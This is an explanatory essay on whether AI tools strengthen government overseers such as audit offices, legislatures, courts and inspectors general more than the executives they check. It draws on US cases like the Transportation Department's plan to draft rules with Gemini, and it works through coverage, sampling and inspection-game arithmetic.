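# When AI Strengthens Oversight Bodies More Than Executives

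## Who checks an executive, and what would it mean for them to gain from AI?

Oversight of the executive means examining how a government uses the powers and money that the law gives it. The executive is the part of government that carries out laws and runs departments. A president heads it in the United States, and a prime minister and cabinet do so in the United Kingdom. Audit offices, legislatures, courts and news organisations do most of the examining. Lee Hamilton, a former member of the US House of Representatives, said the purpose of oversight is to "determine what happens after a law is passed". The Congressional Research Service quotes him in its *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook for members of Congress and their staff.

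Both executives and the bodies that oversee them can use artificial intelligence. An agency can use it to process benefit claims or draft rules, and an auditor can use much the same software to review them afterwards. But auditors' use of AI may not keep pace with agencies' use.

### The overseers and their powers

A supreme audit institution is a country's national public audit office. In the United States this is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which Congress set up in 1921 outside the executive departments to investigate how the government receives and spends public funds. The United Kingdom has the National Audit Office. These offices can show in their reports that a programme wastes money and recommend a remedy, but they generally cannot make the agency adopt it.

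Legislatures have stronger tools. They can summon witnesses, demand documents, rewrite the law and cut off a programme's money, and the Congressional Research Service counts the yearly spending process among the most effective of these. Whether they use them depends on politics. *Congressional Oversight* (Kamarck, 2016) cites research which found that oversight in the US Congress surges when the president's opponents control it, and also in the first years after one party wins the presidency and both chambers, when committees review the previous president's policies.

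Courts can issue binding orders that make an agency stop, pay or decide again, but only after somebody with a legal grievance sues. The press can publish without waiting for a lawsuit, but it can't order an agency to do anything, so it depends on voters, legislators or judges to react.

The United States also keeps watchdogs inside the executive. An inspector general audits and investigates one department or agency from within, and federal law provides for 73 of them. They get things that outsiders have to fight for, such as direct access to the agency's records and a protected channel for complaints from its employees. But their position also leaves them vulnerable, because the president appoints and can remove the inspectors general of the main departments, and agency heads appoint and can remove many of the others. The heads of eight agencies, including Defense and Justice, can also halt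 an inquiry for national security and a few other reasons. Inspectors general report the problems they find to the head of the agency and to Congress, but cannot correct them themselves.

Inspectors general's legal protections were tested in January 2025, when President Trump dismissed a group of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and written reasons that the law requires. Eight of them sued. In September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, held that the president had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, noting that he could follow the procedure and remove them again after 30 days, CBS News reported. According to the think tank CBPP's *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries*, the president left most of the posts without a nominee for more than eight months, and career officials filled in.

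PYMNTS reported that Reyes put the rest of the case on hold to await a Supreme Court decision on the removal of a Federal Trade Commission leader. That decision, issued in June 2026, ended a ninety-year-old arrangement under which Congress could shield the leaders of expert agencies from dismissal, as Caputo (2026) recounts in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. Better software would not help an inspector general in this position, whose weakness is insecure tenure.

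### Why overseers start behind

Every overseer has less information than the executive it checks, because the executive holds the records and employs the experts. Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, observes that agencies mostly control the production of the records on which congressional oversight relies. Those records are also hard to get through. When the US Environmental Protection Agency last revised its limit on fine particles in the air, changing that one number took three years, drew 700,000 public comments and ended in a 200-page explanation. A committee aide who wants to know whether the number is right has to work through that material first.

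During the deliberations over *Chevron*, a dispute about air pollution rules, even Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." In Caputo's reading of the history, overseers who could not judge the substance of a decision learned to police its procedure instead. A judge with no training in epidemiology can still ask whether the agency kept a record, gave reasons and answered objections. Agencies responded by putting more work into paperwork that would survive review, which made the records even longer.

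Sometimes the executive refuses to hand the material over. The watchdog group POGO describes in *How Congress can Strengthen its Oversight Capacity* how US Justice Department lawyers assert broad privileges to withhold documents and testimony, so Congress must go to court and the investigation often becomes moot before the case ends.

The standard account of how a legislature with a small staff oversees the executive comes from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984). In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems on its own initiative. It "examines a sample of executive-agency activities" to catch violations and discourage others, as in annual budget hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress writes rules that let citizens and interest groups inspect decisions, complain about them and seek remedies, and it responds when someone raises a problem.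 McCubbins and Schwartz thought relying on outsiders was a sensible division of labour and no proof of neglect, because outsiders watch more of the government, in more depth, than Congress could.

Kamarck, a scholar at the Brookings Institution, is more worried. She argues that Congress patrols too little, because patrols take time and win few votes while alarms make headlines, and so it learns about failures only after they have become crises. She reports that, excluding the committees that control spending, the House of Representatives held 782 oversight hearings in the first six months of 1983 and 287 in the same months of 1997, and that the Senate saw a similar decline.

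AI could make patrols in particular more thorough. A committee or an auditor takes a sample because reading everything takes too much work, and software that does the reading can bring them closer to checking it all. This matters most for harms that set off no alarm. Suppose a benefits system wrongly turns down one applicant in fifty. Each of those people sees only their own rejection, so none of them can see the pattern.

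Overseers who rely on others to report wrongdoing also have a lot to read. Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year, according to December 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee by New Jersey's chief AI strategist (Noveck, in *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*). Most are requests and opinions rather than reports of wrongdoing, which makes the reports harder to find.

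### From a record to a consequence

However it begins, a check has four steps, and if any of them fails, the executive carries on as before. The overseer must obtain the data, detect a problem in it, understand the problem well enough to defend the finding, and bring about a consequence, such as a repayment, a new law, a resignation or a court order.

One institution rarely does all of this alone. In March 2013, as Kamarck notes, GAO reported serious problems with scheduling and backlogs at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former US soldiers. Auditors therefore had the data and understood at least part of the problem. The broad response in Congress came in 2014, after CNN, other outlets and the department's inspector general reported very long waits for care and the deaths of veterans on waiting lists. Members of both parties then opened investigations, and Congress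 passed a law. The press seems to have given legislators a reason to act that year, which the audit report had not.

AI mainly helps overseers detect problems and understand records. Software can go through every payment or case file and flag the odd ones for a person to examine. It can also answer questions about a long rulemaking record. Caputo imagines committee staff asking which assumptions drive an agency's cost estimate, and how the conclusion changes under different ones. Models make mistakes, so someone still has to verify a flagged case before an auditor signs a report that relies on it. The time this takes limits how many findings an office can vouch for.

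AI helps much less at the two ends of the chain, obtaining records and imposing consequences. It can draft a request for records, but it cannot make an agency answer. That requires a legal right to the records and a system that kept them. Imposing consequences takes both the power and the will to do so. Caputo, who is hopeful about the technology, concedes that AI cannot compel legislators to oversee agencies if they would rather avoid the trouble or have someone to blame.

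It also matters which AI an overseer can use, and on whose machines. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which its developer sets by training it on data. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. A closed model is available only through its developer's service or a licensed host, so an overseer that uses one depends on an outside company. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. All models need compute, the owned or rented hardware they run on.

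### Doing twice the work and falling behind

An overseer makes a relative gain when its ability to check the executive grows more than the executive's ability to act unchecked. The balance between them depends on this relative gain, because an overseer can use AI to do more than before while the executive's ability to act unchecked grows just as much or more.

In an invented example, an agency decides 10,000 cases a year and an auditor examines 200 of them. The auditor's coverage, the share of executive actions that an overseer examines, is 2%. After both adopt AI, the auditor doubles its output to 400 cases, while the agency automates its first decisions and handles 50,000. Coverage falls to 0.8%, and the number of cases that nobody outside the agency examines rises from 9,800 to 49,600. The auditor can truthfully report its most productive year even though the agency is freer than before.

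The auditor would have had to examine 1,000 cases to keep its coverage the same. In general, when output is measured in cases, an overseer gains relative to the executive only if its output grows by a larger factor than the executive's, that is, only if its coverage rises.

The weakness of counting cases is that it treats them all alike. Suppose 1% of the agency's decisions are unlawful, both before and after. An auditor who picks 200 of the original 10,000 at random will find about two of the 100 unlawful ones. Suppose the auditor then uses AI to choose which 400 of the 50,000 to open, and a quarter of those turn out to be unlawful. The auditor finds 100 of the 500 unlawful decisions. Coverage has fallen by more than half, but the share of unlawful decisions found has risen from 2% to 20%. An overseer can therefore review a smaller share of decisions and still find a larger share of the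 unlawful ones, provided that its screening works and it can see all the files from which it chooses. Neither percentage means much, however, if the agency ignores the findings.

### Where the two sides start

The United States publishes a list of its government's AI uses, which gives at least a rough baseline. The 2025 inventory, completed in April 2026, has 3,611 entries, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies classed 445 as high-impact, meaning their output is the principal basis for a decision or action with serious effects. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of those.

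The total could understate or overstate the government's use of AI. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report. Under *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) from OMB, the White House budget office, other agencies need not individually list many uses of ordinary commercial software unless they are high-impact. But only 1,818 of the entries were in use or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*. Estimates of growth also differ. Government Executive reports a 105% rise from 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69%, using a higher 2024 count, and suggests that clearer reporting instructions may explain part of the rise.

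According to Brookings, the inventory entries for more than 85% of high-impact systems already in use lacked some of the information about risk safeguards that agencies must provide. An overseer who starts from the inventory will therefore have incomplete information about most of these systems.

But Congress has been losing staff and expertise for decades. Congressional committee staff are roughly 40% smaller than in 1980, Noveck testified, and the in-house expertise at GAO, the Congressional Research Service and the Congressional Budget Office has shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. Much of the loss is old. Kamarck traces the steepest fall to 1995, when a new Republican majority kept a campaign promise to cut committee staff by a third and the House lost about 800 committee posts in a year. In 2016 she counted 7,203 people in the personal offices of members of Congress, or one for every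 375 of the some 2.7 million civilian federal employees. Many of those staff worked in local offices on constituents' individual problems.

This weakness predates AI. The numbers also can't be combined into a meaningful ratio, because one entry in the inventory may be a chatbot and another a system that screens every claim a department receives. Headcounts are becoming a worse guide too. Caputo points out that the executive has been cutting its expert workforce since 2025 while adopting AI, so fewer officials may soon be making more decisions.

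Brazil's Federal Senate has let citizens submit questions for witnesses at committee hearings since 2015. Its staff have begun to use AI to group similar questions, pick out unusual ones and flag those that address the central issue, but people still choose which questions reach the committee chair. Noveck reports 46,000 questions across 546 hearings in 2023 and 69,000 across 440 hearings in 2024, an increase from about 84 per hearing to about 157. Senators responded to roughly nine in ten.

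The arrangement feeds the public's alarms into a routine patrol. It is unclear how much of the growth AI explains, because the Senate also invites people who took part in earlier hearings on related subjects, and that practice alone raises participation three- to fourfold. Whether the result is a relative gain also depends on how much more Brazil's ministries were doing with AI over the same two years.

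## Does AI favour executives unless something is done?

AI might add to the advantage that executives already have over their overseers. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that the United States is heading in that direction. A law professor who used to work in the Justice Department's National Security Division, he describes five ways AI could concentrate power in the presidency. Four expand what a president can do through emergency powers, law enforcement, government messaging and national security operations. The other tightens the president's control over the officials who carry out the work. He thinks all five fit within current constitutional law and need only technology that exists or will exist within a few years.

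### Doing more

US presidents gain extra powers when they declare a national emergency. More than 40 declared emergencies were in force when Rozenshtein spoke, and courts usually defer to the president in such cases. He forecasts that hostile states will use AI to attack power grids, banks and water systems so persistently that the sense of emergency never ends, and that the surveillance a president sets up after one attack will still be running when the next one comes. To interrupt this, he suggests that Congress pass a law making declarations lapse after 30 or 60 days unless renewed, but he doubts that Congress could override a veto.

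Rozenshtein argues that no government has enough investigators and prosecutors to pursue every breach of the law, so officials choose their cases and let many minor offenders go. Congress set harsh penalties on that understanding. If software could identify everyone who had overstayed a visa and open a case against each of them, existing statutes would punish far more people than Congress expected. He admits that this might also be fairer, because software could treat identical breaches the same way. But his visa system is hypothetical, and a real one would still need officers and courtrooms to deal with everyone it found.

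The messaging scenario is the most speculative. The US Constitution's free speech clause does not limit how much the government itself may say, and AI lets it say different things to millions of people at almost no cost. Rozenshtein imagines a scandal in 2027 in which a president's system floods social media with tailored messages that discredit a congressional investigation. News of the investigation also vanishes from people's feeds, which could happen only if the platforms agreed to demote it. He adds that in national security, official secrecy would hide systems that even their operators cannot fully explain.

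A president with these powers could certainly do more, though it is less clear that the president could do so unchecked. An automated system that opens a million cases also produces a file for each one, and an auditor's software could search those files if the auditor can get them.

### Getting officials to comply

In 1952 Harry Truman predicted that his successor, General Eisenhower, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and nothing would happen. A president cannot know what nearly three million employees are deciding. Some delay or quietly resist instructions, and others do not know what the president wants. According to unitary executive theory, all executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore be able to direct everyone who uses it. The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on dismissals moved the law a long way towards that theory. But a president who can dismiss an agency's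 head still does not know what a claims examiner there decided this morning, and Rozenshtein thinks this practical limit has always mattered more than the legal one.

He argues that AI could remove it. Developers would train a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and correct it by periodically showing the president a sample of its decisions. Officials would have to check their memos and decisions with it. The model could then give a presidential opinion on subjects the president may never have thought about, such as wetlands permits or organic food labels.

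O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, go further and consider AI agents that replace officials altogether. A civil servant has reasons to refuse an illegal order. The law protects those who refuse, a later administration may prosecute those who comply, and many people have political or moral limits. An AI agent has no career to lose and can't be imprisoned. O'Keefe and colleagues expect developers to build such agents to obey unless the law requires something else, and they note that an agent will not leak to the press. Reluctant officials stop some abuses before outside overseers hear of them, so replacing those officials would leave auditors and courts with more abuses to catch.

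Parts of this already exist. The US Department of Health and Human Services has deployed two tools that look for grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes, according to the federal technology news site FedScoop. Palantir, a data analysis company, supplies both. In *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) say the grant screening is one of the entries in the federal inventory that will alarm many readers. They also point out that agencies are supposed to follow executive orders, and that the objection is really to the policy.

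Rozenshtein's own example is less certain than he first made it sound. He said in the lecture that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to a mass email. That December, in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with the law professor Jack Goldsmith, he said that he was relying on press reports and did not know how far the team had got.

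In another DOGE project, staff used ChatGPT to classify humanities grants by their connection to diversity and to draft the reasons. A court sharply criticised this as evidence of arbitrary and discriminatory action, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Defunding DEI Hits a Legal Wall*. The screening was quick, but it gave the grant recipients something to challenge.

Goldsmith doubted that anyone could train a model on a president's preferences. After US forces struck a suspected drug-smuggling boat twice in September 2025, Trump said he would not have wanted the second strike, and Goldsmith asked why an AI system would have judged his wishes better than the commanders did. Rozenshtein conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable, but replied that AI matters least in such prominent cases and that a model only has to represent the president better than the current chain of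 officials does. By the end he was defending a more modest claim, that even a 10% more powerful executive would be a very big deal. This claim is easier to believe, and an increase of that size would still be serious for anyone whose job is to check the executive.

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, argue that officials at every level of a bureaucracy have to choose between conflicting goals, rather than mainly passing orders down. The US Work Projects Administration, a Depression-era job-creation agency, had to weigh stimulating the economy against giving the unemployed immediate help. Better computing does not settle such a choice, because nobody has defined the right balance. This objection holds however capable the models become, but it is weaker against Rozenshtein's modest claim, since a president who wants such conflicts settled in a particular direction may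 need only a rough guide to push officials that way. Farrell and Shalizi report that a senior Pentagon official already wants employees to have AI agents check their proposed actions against the national defence strategy.

A president also needs agencies to be capable, not just obedient. *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity* (Bednar 2025) divides presidential power over policy into control of an agency and the agency's capacity, meaning a well-managed staff with expertise and experience. An administration that replaces its experts with AI becomes stronger only if the AI can do the experts' work. Some people have counted on this. Shortly after Trump's second election, Farrell or Shalizi asked someone close to DOGE whether firing large numbers of specialists would endanger national security. The person replied that it would not matter, because AI would match human abilities in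 general by 2026 and the government would have to cut most of those jobs anyway.

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, agrees with Rozenshtein that AI could concentrate presidential power, but he expects the large gain to come from information flowing up to the president rather than preferences flowing down. He imagines a single model in the Oval Office that draws on separate AI agents, each with access to classified and unclassified data from part of the government. The president would consult it as an adviser, much as some company chief executives now consult AI. This version looks easier to build because it does not require three million people to change how they make decisions.

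Most current restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which DiNapoli says do not legally bind the president. Constitutional limits on surveillance would still apply, and the law on presidential records might too. Congress could also refuse to fund the president's AI model unless it logged the president's questions and the model's answers.

A president who relied on such a model might still learn less than expected. Farrell and Shalizi describe how senior Chinese officials judged provincial leaders by measures such as economic growth, and the provinces learned to manipulate the figures. Officials whose careers depend on an AI summary have the same incentive to shape the documents that go into it. Farrell and Shalizi think it is an open question whether senior officials or their subordinates will gain the advantage.

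### Can the other branches keep up?

Overseers can keep a stronger executive in check if they grow stronger too, but O'Keefe and colleagues hypothesise that, "absent specific countervailing policy measures", further advances in AI are likely to empower the executive at the expense of Congress and the courts. One reason is that data centres and AI models are easier to control centrally than a skilled workforce is, so organisations that can act as one will gain most. A president can direct a whole branch of government to adopt a tool, while Congress has hundreds of members who tend to put their party's interests ahead of Congress's. The executive also has far more tasks to automate than the other branches.

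These observations about Congress and the executive are sound and were true long before AI, but they don't apply equally to every overseer. An audit office has a single head and can adopt software without winning over a divided chamber. The number of tasks AI can do for each body is also a poor guide to whom it favours. An auditor needs only a few uses for AI that raise the share of unlawful decisions it finds, even if a benefits department has many more uses.

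Franklin De Vrieze of the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British organisation that works with parliaments abroad, makes a similar argument in the University of Birmingham's *Parliaments must modernise to avoid AI-induced executive dominance*. He expects the balance of power to shift further towards executives within a few years unless the other branches invest in comparable technology. The few parliaments that had begun to use AI used it to transcribe debates, help draft amendments, sort public submissions and run chatbots. Some of these uses free up staff, but few help committees find out what ministries have done.

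De Vrieze worries most about poorer countries, where parliaments may lack the money, equipment and expertise to keep up. Governments there can buy AI from abroad before anyone can examine it. He reports that Chinese companies have supplied surveillance systems to countries including Ecuador, Zimbabwe and Serbia, and that government agencies have used such systems to monitor opponents and journalists with little parliamentary oversight. However, his forecast that AI will generally favour executives assumes that parliaments stay slow, and a parliament can change that by spending money on staff and training.

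### Why overseers might gain

*Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes AI as strengthening whoever uses it, whether an agency, a judge or a legislator, with no inherent tilt towards executives. In 2023 a judge in Colombia became the first to use AI publicly to help make a ruling, and a US appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, has since used it for second opinions on the ordinary meaning of words in statutes. By the end of 2024, a fifth of the staff in US state legislatures reported using AI and another two-fifths were considering it.

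In France, the government itself produced a model to help Parliament consider amendments. Such a model is useful, but a parliament that depends on it is relying on the government it is supposed to check. Schneier and Sanders also warn that legislators' offices might use AI mainly to write down what party leaders or interest groups want, and so give up their own power.

Their examples establish that overseers can use AI too. They do not settle who gains more.

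Caputo offers a reason to think that overseers could gain more from AI than they did from earlier technologies. His history starts with the railways. In 1871 a speeding train hit a stationary one at Revere, Massachusetts, and killed 29 people, yet an investigation found that the railway company had broken no law. US track grew from 9,000 miles in 1850 to 166,000 in 1890, and courts and legislatures could not cope with the accidents or the disputes over prices. Governments therefore set up commissions of experts, including the federal Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887. These experts understood railway economics, which most of the judges and legislators who were supposed to check them did not.

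Caputo describes a "capability-accountability trap", in which a government has to become more sophisticated to deal with complicated problems, but this makes it harder for outsiders to understand and control. He sees this pattern in the 1930s, when agencies ran national programmes with statistics and punch cards, and after the Second World War, when they began to use computer models to regulate pollution and other risks. Each time, the government could do more, and its overseers fell back on checking whether it had followed procedure.

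He argues that accountability depends on "scrutability", meaning how easily outsiders can understand what the government decided, why, and who was responsible. Earlier technology sometimes helped by producing standard records, but scarce human experts still had to read them. AI can do some of that reading. If it makes complicated decisions easy enough to understand, overseers could check a sophisticated government without first making it simpler.

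He also sees an advantage in the centralisation that worries Rozenshtein. If one of several thousand examiners is biased, a judge who reverses one of that examiner's decisions changes little else. But if a single AI system helps to decide every case, one order to correct it affects them all. Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that it would already be fairly easy to build a model that scores every asylum application, and that a president could tune it towards approval or refusal. An auditor would then have a single setting to inspect, which would be much easier than tracing quiet hints to a thousand human officers. The auditor can't inspect it, though, if the agency keeps no record of the setting or won't show it to anyone.

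The railway history is well documented, though Caputo acknowledges that politics also shaped these institutions and that he chose to stress technology. He forecasts that the cost of understanding government will grow more slowly than the complexity of what it does. The rest of his argument depends on institutions, since he wants new laws requiring agencies to document and audit their AI. Without safeguards, agencies could use the same tools to mislead people. Caputo warns that an agency running the chatbot that explains its own proposed rule could play down the costs without saying anything false.

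### How soon any of this could happen

Even those who fear a stronger executive accept that governments are slow to adopt technology. O'Keefe and colleagues call government adoption of software "famously slow and clumsy", and say that the most advanced AI has not yet fundamentally changed how the US executive works. Brookings found that the pace of adoption varied significantly between agencies. Goldsmith was very sceptical that the US government could build anything like a presidential oracle in three to five years. Rozenshtein agreed about an all-encompassing oracle, but thought that AI could be used sooner for narrow, high-volume decisions such as asylum claims.

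The internet's history gives reason to doubt that change will be rapid. The share of Americans using it rose from under 1% in 1990 to 93% in 2023, but Caputo says federal agencies mostly moved their existing paperwork online. He mainly blames procedure. An agency that redesigns a process has to get approval from other offices and often invite public comment, and then faces lawsuits from those who benefited from the old one.

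DOGE's failures are weak evidence that government cannot use AI. Schneier on Security's *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI in Government* attributes them to how the administration used the technology, and suggests that AI could instead have sped up disability claims by doing a preliminary review of the documents. The technology's limits are unlikely to hold governments back. Rozenshtein expected AI to produce advanced mathematical proofs by 2030 at the latest, and it was doing so in 2026.

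Delay gives overseers time to hire staff and obtain tools before agencies automate their most important decisions, but it does not automatically favour them, since legislatures and courts are slow as well. Some constraints on the executive may also be weakening. The current administration has ordered agencies to adopt AI faster and has made it easier to dismiss career officials, who might otherwise have objected.

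### What both sides accept

Nobody in this dispute thinks the outcome is fixed. Rozenshtein ends by calling the future he describes a choice, and proposes an independent inspector general for AI and more technical expertise in Congress. O'Keefe and colleagues ask which AI tools could help courts and legislators close the gap, and whether it would be worth developing those tools faster. Sanders and Schneier point to a 2016 French law that requires the government to tell people when it has automated a decision about them and to let them appeal to a human. De Vrieze wants parliaments to invest, and Caputo wants agencies to document and audit their AI.

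Rozenshtein, O'Keefe, Winter and De Vrieze expect AI to strengthen the executive more than its overseers if nobody acts. Schneier and Sanders think the outcome depends on who uses AI and for what. Caputo is the most optimistic about overseers, but he is counting on reforms that nobody has yet adopted. He says he would be wrong if the cost of auditing AI systems rose in step with their complexity, because his reforms would then just add paperwork.

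## Is checking government action cheaper than producing it?

If AI lets governments produce decisions with little work but checking them still takes a lot of work, overseers will fall behind even with software as good as the executive's. Rulemaking is a useful test case because the top lawyer of one US department told colleagues that he wanted a high volume of rules.

### The Transportation Department's plan

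In December 2025 more than 100 employees of the US Department of Transportation watched a demonstration of Gemini, Google's AI model, drafting a regulation. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported the plan behind it in January 2026, using internal records and interviews with six staff members. The presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. He typed a few keywords and got back what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces a rule it wants to make. One employee recalled that the text of the rule itself seemed to be missing.

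The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told a meeting in January that getting a draft out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House regulatory review, in 30 days. A complex rule can take months or years to write. According to the meeting notes, he said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone." An employee said the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule.

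A rule drafted in 20 minutes still takes longer to issue, because the agency has to publish the proposal, deal with the public's comments and justify the final version. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers, so some of Gemini's output would only replace work those people used to do. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

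The plan's progress since then is hard to establish. In April 2026 a law article, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), still described it as reportedly planned. The same month, the Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) restored and expanded rulemaking procedures that the department had scrapped in 2021. On 3 June its road safety agency published 14 final rules at once, according to the law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). These rules removed obsolete text, and the agency had proposed them in May 2025, well before the Gemini demonstration, so they are weak evidence that the plan has gone ahead.

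In an AI policy dated 26 August, the Department of Transportation (2026) requires a qualified employee to review and validate any AI results that go into a final action document. The policy, which does not mention Gemini, also requires the department to delete prompts and outputs after seven days, though staff must save elsewhere anything that counts as an official record. It is unclear whether Gemini has drafted any rule that the department has published. The department's public list of AI uses, the *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), does not help because it covers October to mid-November 2025. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) The department does use AI agents to sort public comments and detect their sentiment, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

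Other parts of the government also want to act in volume. *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations in push to save $1.5T* (Revell, 2026) reports a July plan that targets 702 federal rules. The Treasury has reported a tool that finds regulations to repeal and drafts the documents. *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process* (Skerry) describes another tool, SweetREX, which could pick the rules to cut, draft the proposal, analyse the comments and draft the final rule, with as much or as little human approval as the agency likes. Skerry, who works for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes the use of AI in rulemaking, says the housing department has not commented on whether it deployed SweetREX. The Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank, writes as though both the department and the consumer finance bureau have used it.

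### How much can an overseer examine?

A simple formula shows what a flood of rules would do to coverage:

coverage = budget ÷ (cost per check × number of actions)

Suppose an overseer has 1,000 staff hours a year, each check takes 10 hours, and an agency takes 200 actions a year. The overseer can check 100 of them, or 50%. AI then lets the agency take ten times as many actions and cuts the time per check from 10 hours to two. The overseer can now check 500 actions a year, but the agency takes 2,000, so coverage falls to 25%. To get back to 50%, the overseer would need twice the staff hours or checks that take one hour each.

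Cutting the time from two hours to one may be much harder than cutting it from ten to two. Suppose that eight of the original ten hours went to reading and two to deciding whether an apparent problem was real. Software that did all the reading would still leave the two hours of deciding, and improving its reading further would not raise coverage.

The same arithmetic applies to the agency. If Gemini did 80% to 90% of the work instantly and employees still did the rest, each employee could produce at most five to ten times as many drafts. The agency can exceed this limit by reviewing its drafts less carefully, which "good enough" seems to allow, but an auditor can't do that with findings the agency will contest.

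But careless drafting makes a rule easier to attack. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, lists the errors that lead US courts to strike down a rule. The agency may have relied on factors that Congress did not intend, ignored an important part of the problem, or given an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is implausible. Final rules often run to hundreds of pages, all of which the agency has to get right. A challenger needs to find only one serious error, so in this respect checking a rule takes less work than producing one.

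Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, suggests that outsiders search the department's new rules for such errors. He also suggests arguing that officials unlawfully rubber-stamped what the AI wrote, though no court has yet tested that argument. Lawyers could reuse much of it from one rule to the next because it does not depend on a rule's subject, and this would lower the cost of each check.

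Reviewers would need to know that an agency had used AI in making a rule. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher describes a comment that his organisation submitted on a proposed federal employment rule. The comment asked whether the agency had used AI and, if so, which product and prompts it had used, what the output was, and how staff had used and checked it. Ascher thinks the law probably obliges agencies to give a reasoned response to comments that make a legal case for disclosure, but he concedes that it may not require them to disclose every use. Without those answers, a reviewer has to infer how the agency used AI from the published text. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports growing concern that AI will make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

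Some of the reading needed to check government action already takes little effort. A platform called FRTracker breaks new federal rules into separate duties, showing who each duty applies to, whether it requires or forbids an action, and what the action is. *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed* (Leahey, 2026) uses it for a monthly statistical summary of regulation. A congressional aide could use a tool like this to see quickly what 50 new rules require, but not whether the agency had good reasons for them.

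### What a sample can and cannot find

Low coverage matters less if the overseer only needs to know whether something is going wrong. Suppose a proportion p of an agency's decisions are faulty and an auditor checks n of them at random. The chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, the auditor must reduce that figure to 5%, which requires a sample of about 3/p decisions.

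When faults are common, checking can keep up with almost any growth in output. If 1% of decisions are faulty, a random sample of 299 cases gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, and it hardly matters whether the agency decides 50,000 cases or 50 million. In the earlier invented example, coverage fell from 2% to 0.8%, but the auditor's chance of finding at least one of the unlawful decisions rose from about 87% to 98% because the sample had doubled.

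Rare faults take much larger samples to find. If 0.01% of cases are faulty, an auditor needs to check about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. Deliberate abuse of power can be rarer still, because an official who wants to punish particular people has no reason to mistreat everyone else. If a tax agency handles a million files and opens improper investigations into 12 journalists, an auditor drawing files at random would have to check about 220,000 for the same chance of finding at least one of the 12.

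These figures also understate the auditor's work, because they assume a complete list of cases and a reviewer who recognises every fault. A reviewer who recognises only half the faults needs about 598 cases instead of 299. Finding one wrongly refused claim also doesn't help the other people the agency refused unless someone traces the cause. Sampling works well for benefit errors that share a cause, but to detect a vendetta the overseer needs a tip-off or a way to search every file.

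### When the prospect of a check deters

An overseer that rarely finds anything may still be doing its job if officials behave because they might be caught. Game theorists study this with inspection games, in which an official decides whether to abuse a power and an overseer decides whether to check. Five quantities determine the outcome. The values in the table are invented.

| Letter | Meaning | In practice | Value |
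|---|---|---|---|
| c | What a check costs the overseer | Staff time, software, quarrels with the agency | 20 |
| a | Chance that a check exposes an abuse that exists | Access to records, the reviewer's skill | 1 |
| v | What exposing an abuse is worth to the overseer | Money recovered, reputation, political advantage | 100 |
| b | What the official gains from an undetected abuse | Money, or a result that the law forbids | 10 |
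| s | What the official loses if a check exposes it | Dismissal, prosecution, humiliation | 30 |

No fixed habit is stable. If the overseer always checks, the official behaves, and checking is a waste of money. But if the overseer then stops checking, the official abuses the power, and checking becomes worthwhile again. In the stable outcome, which game theorists call a mixed equilibrium, each side acts unpredictably, at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

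The overseer breaks even on a check when the abuse rate is c ÷ (a × v). The official breaks even on an abuse when the checking rate is b ÷ (a × (b + s)). With the values in the table, the official abuses the power 20% of the time and the overseer checks 25% of the time.

Now suppose AI cuts the cost of a check from 20 to 2. Abuse falls from 20% to 2%, while the checking rate stays at 25%. Cheap checks are worth making even on slight suspicion, so the official can abuse power much less often before the overseer would start checking everything. This is the best theoretical case for AI-assisted oversight, since cheaper checks greatly reduce abuse without the overseer doing any more checking.

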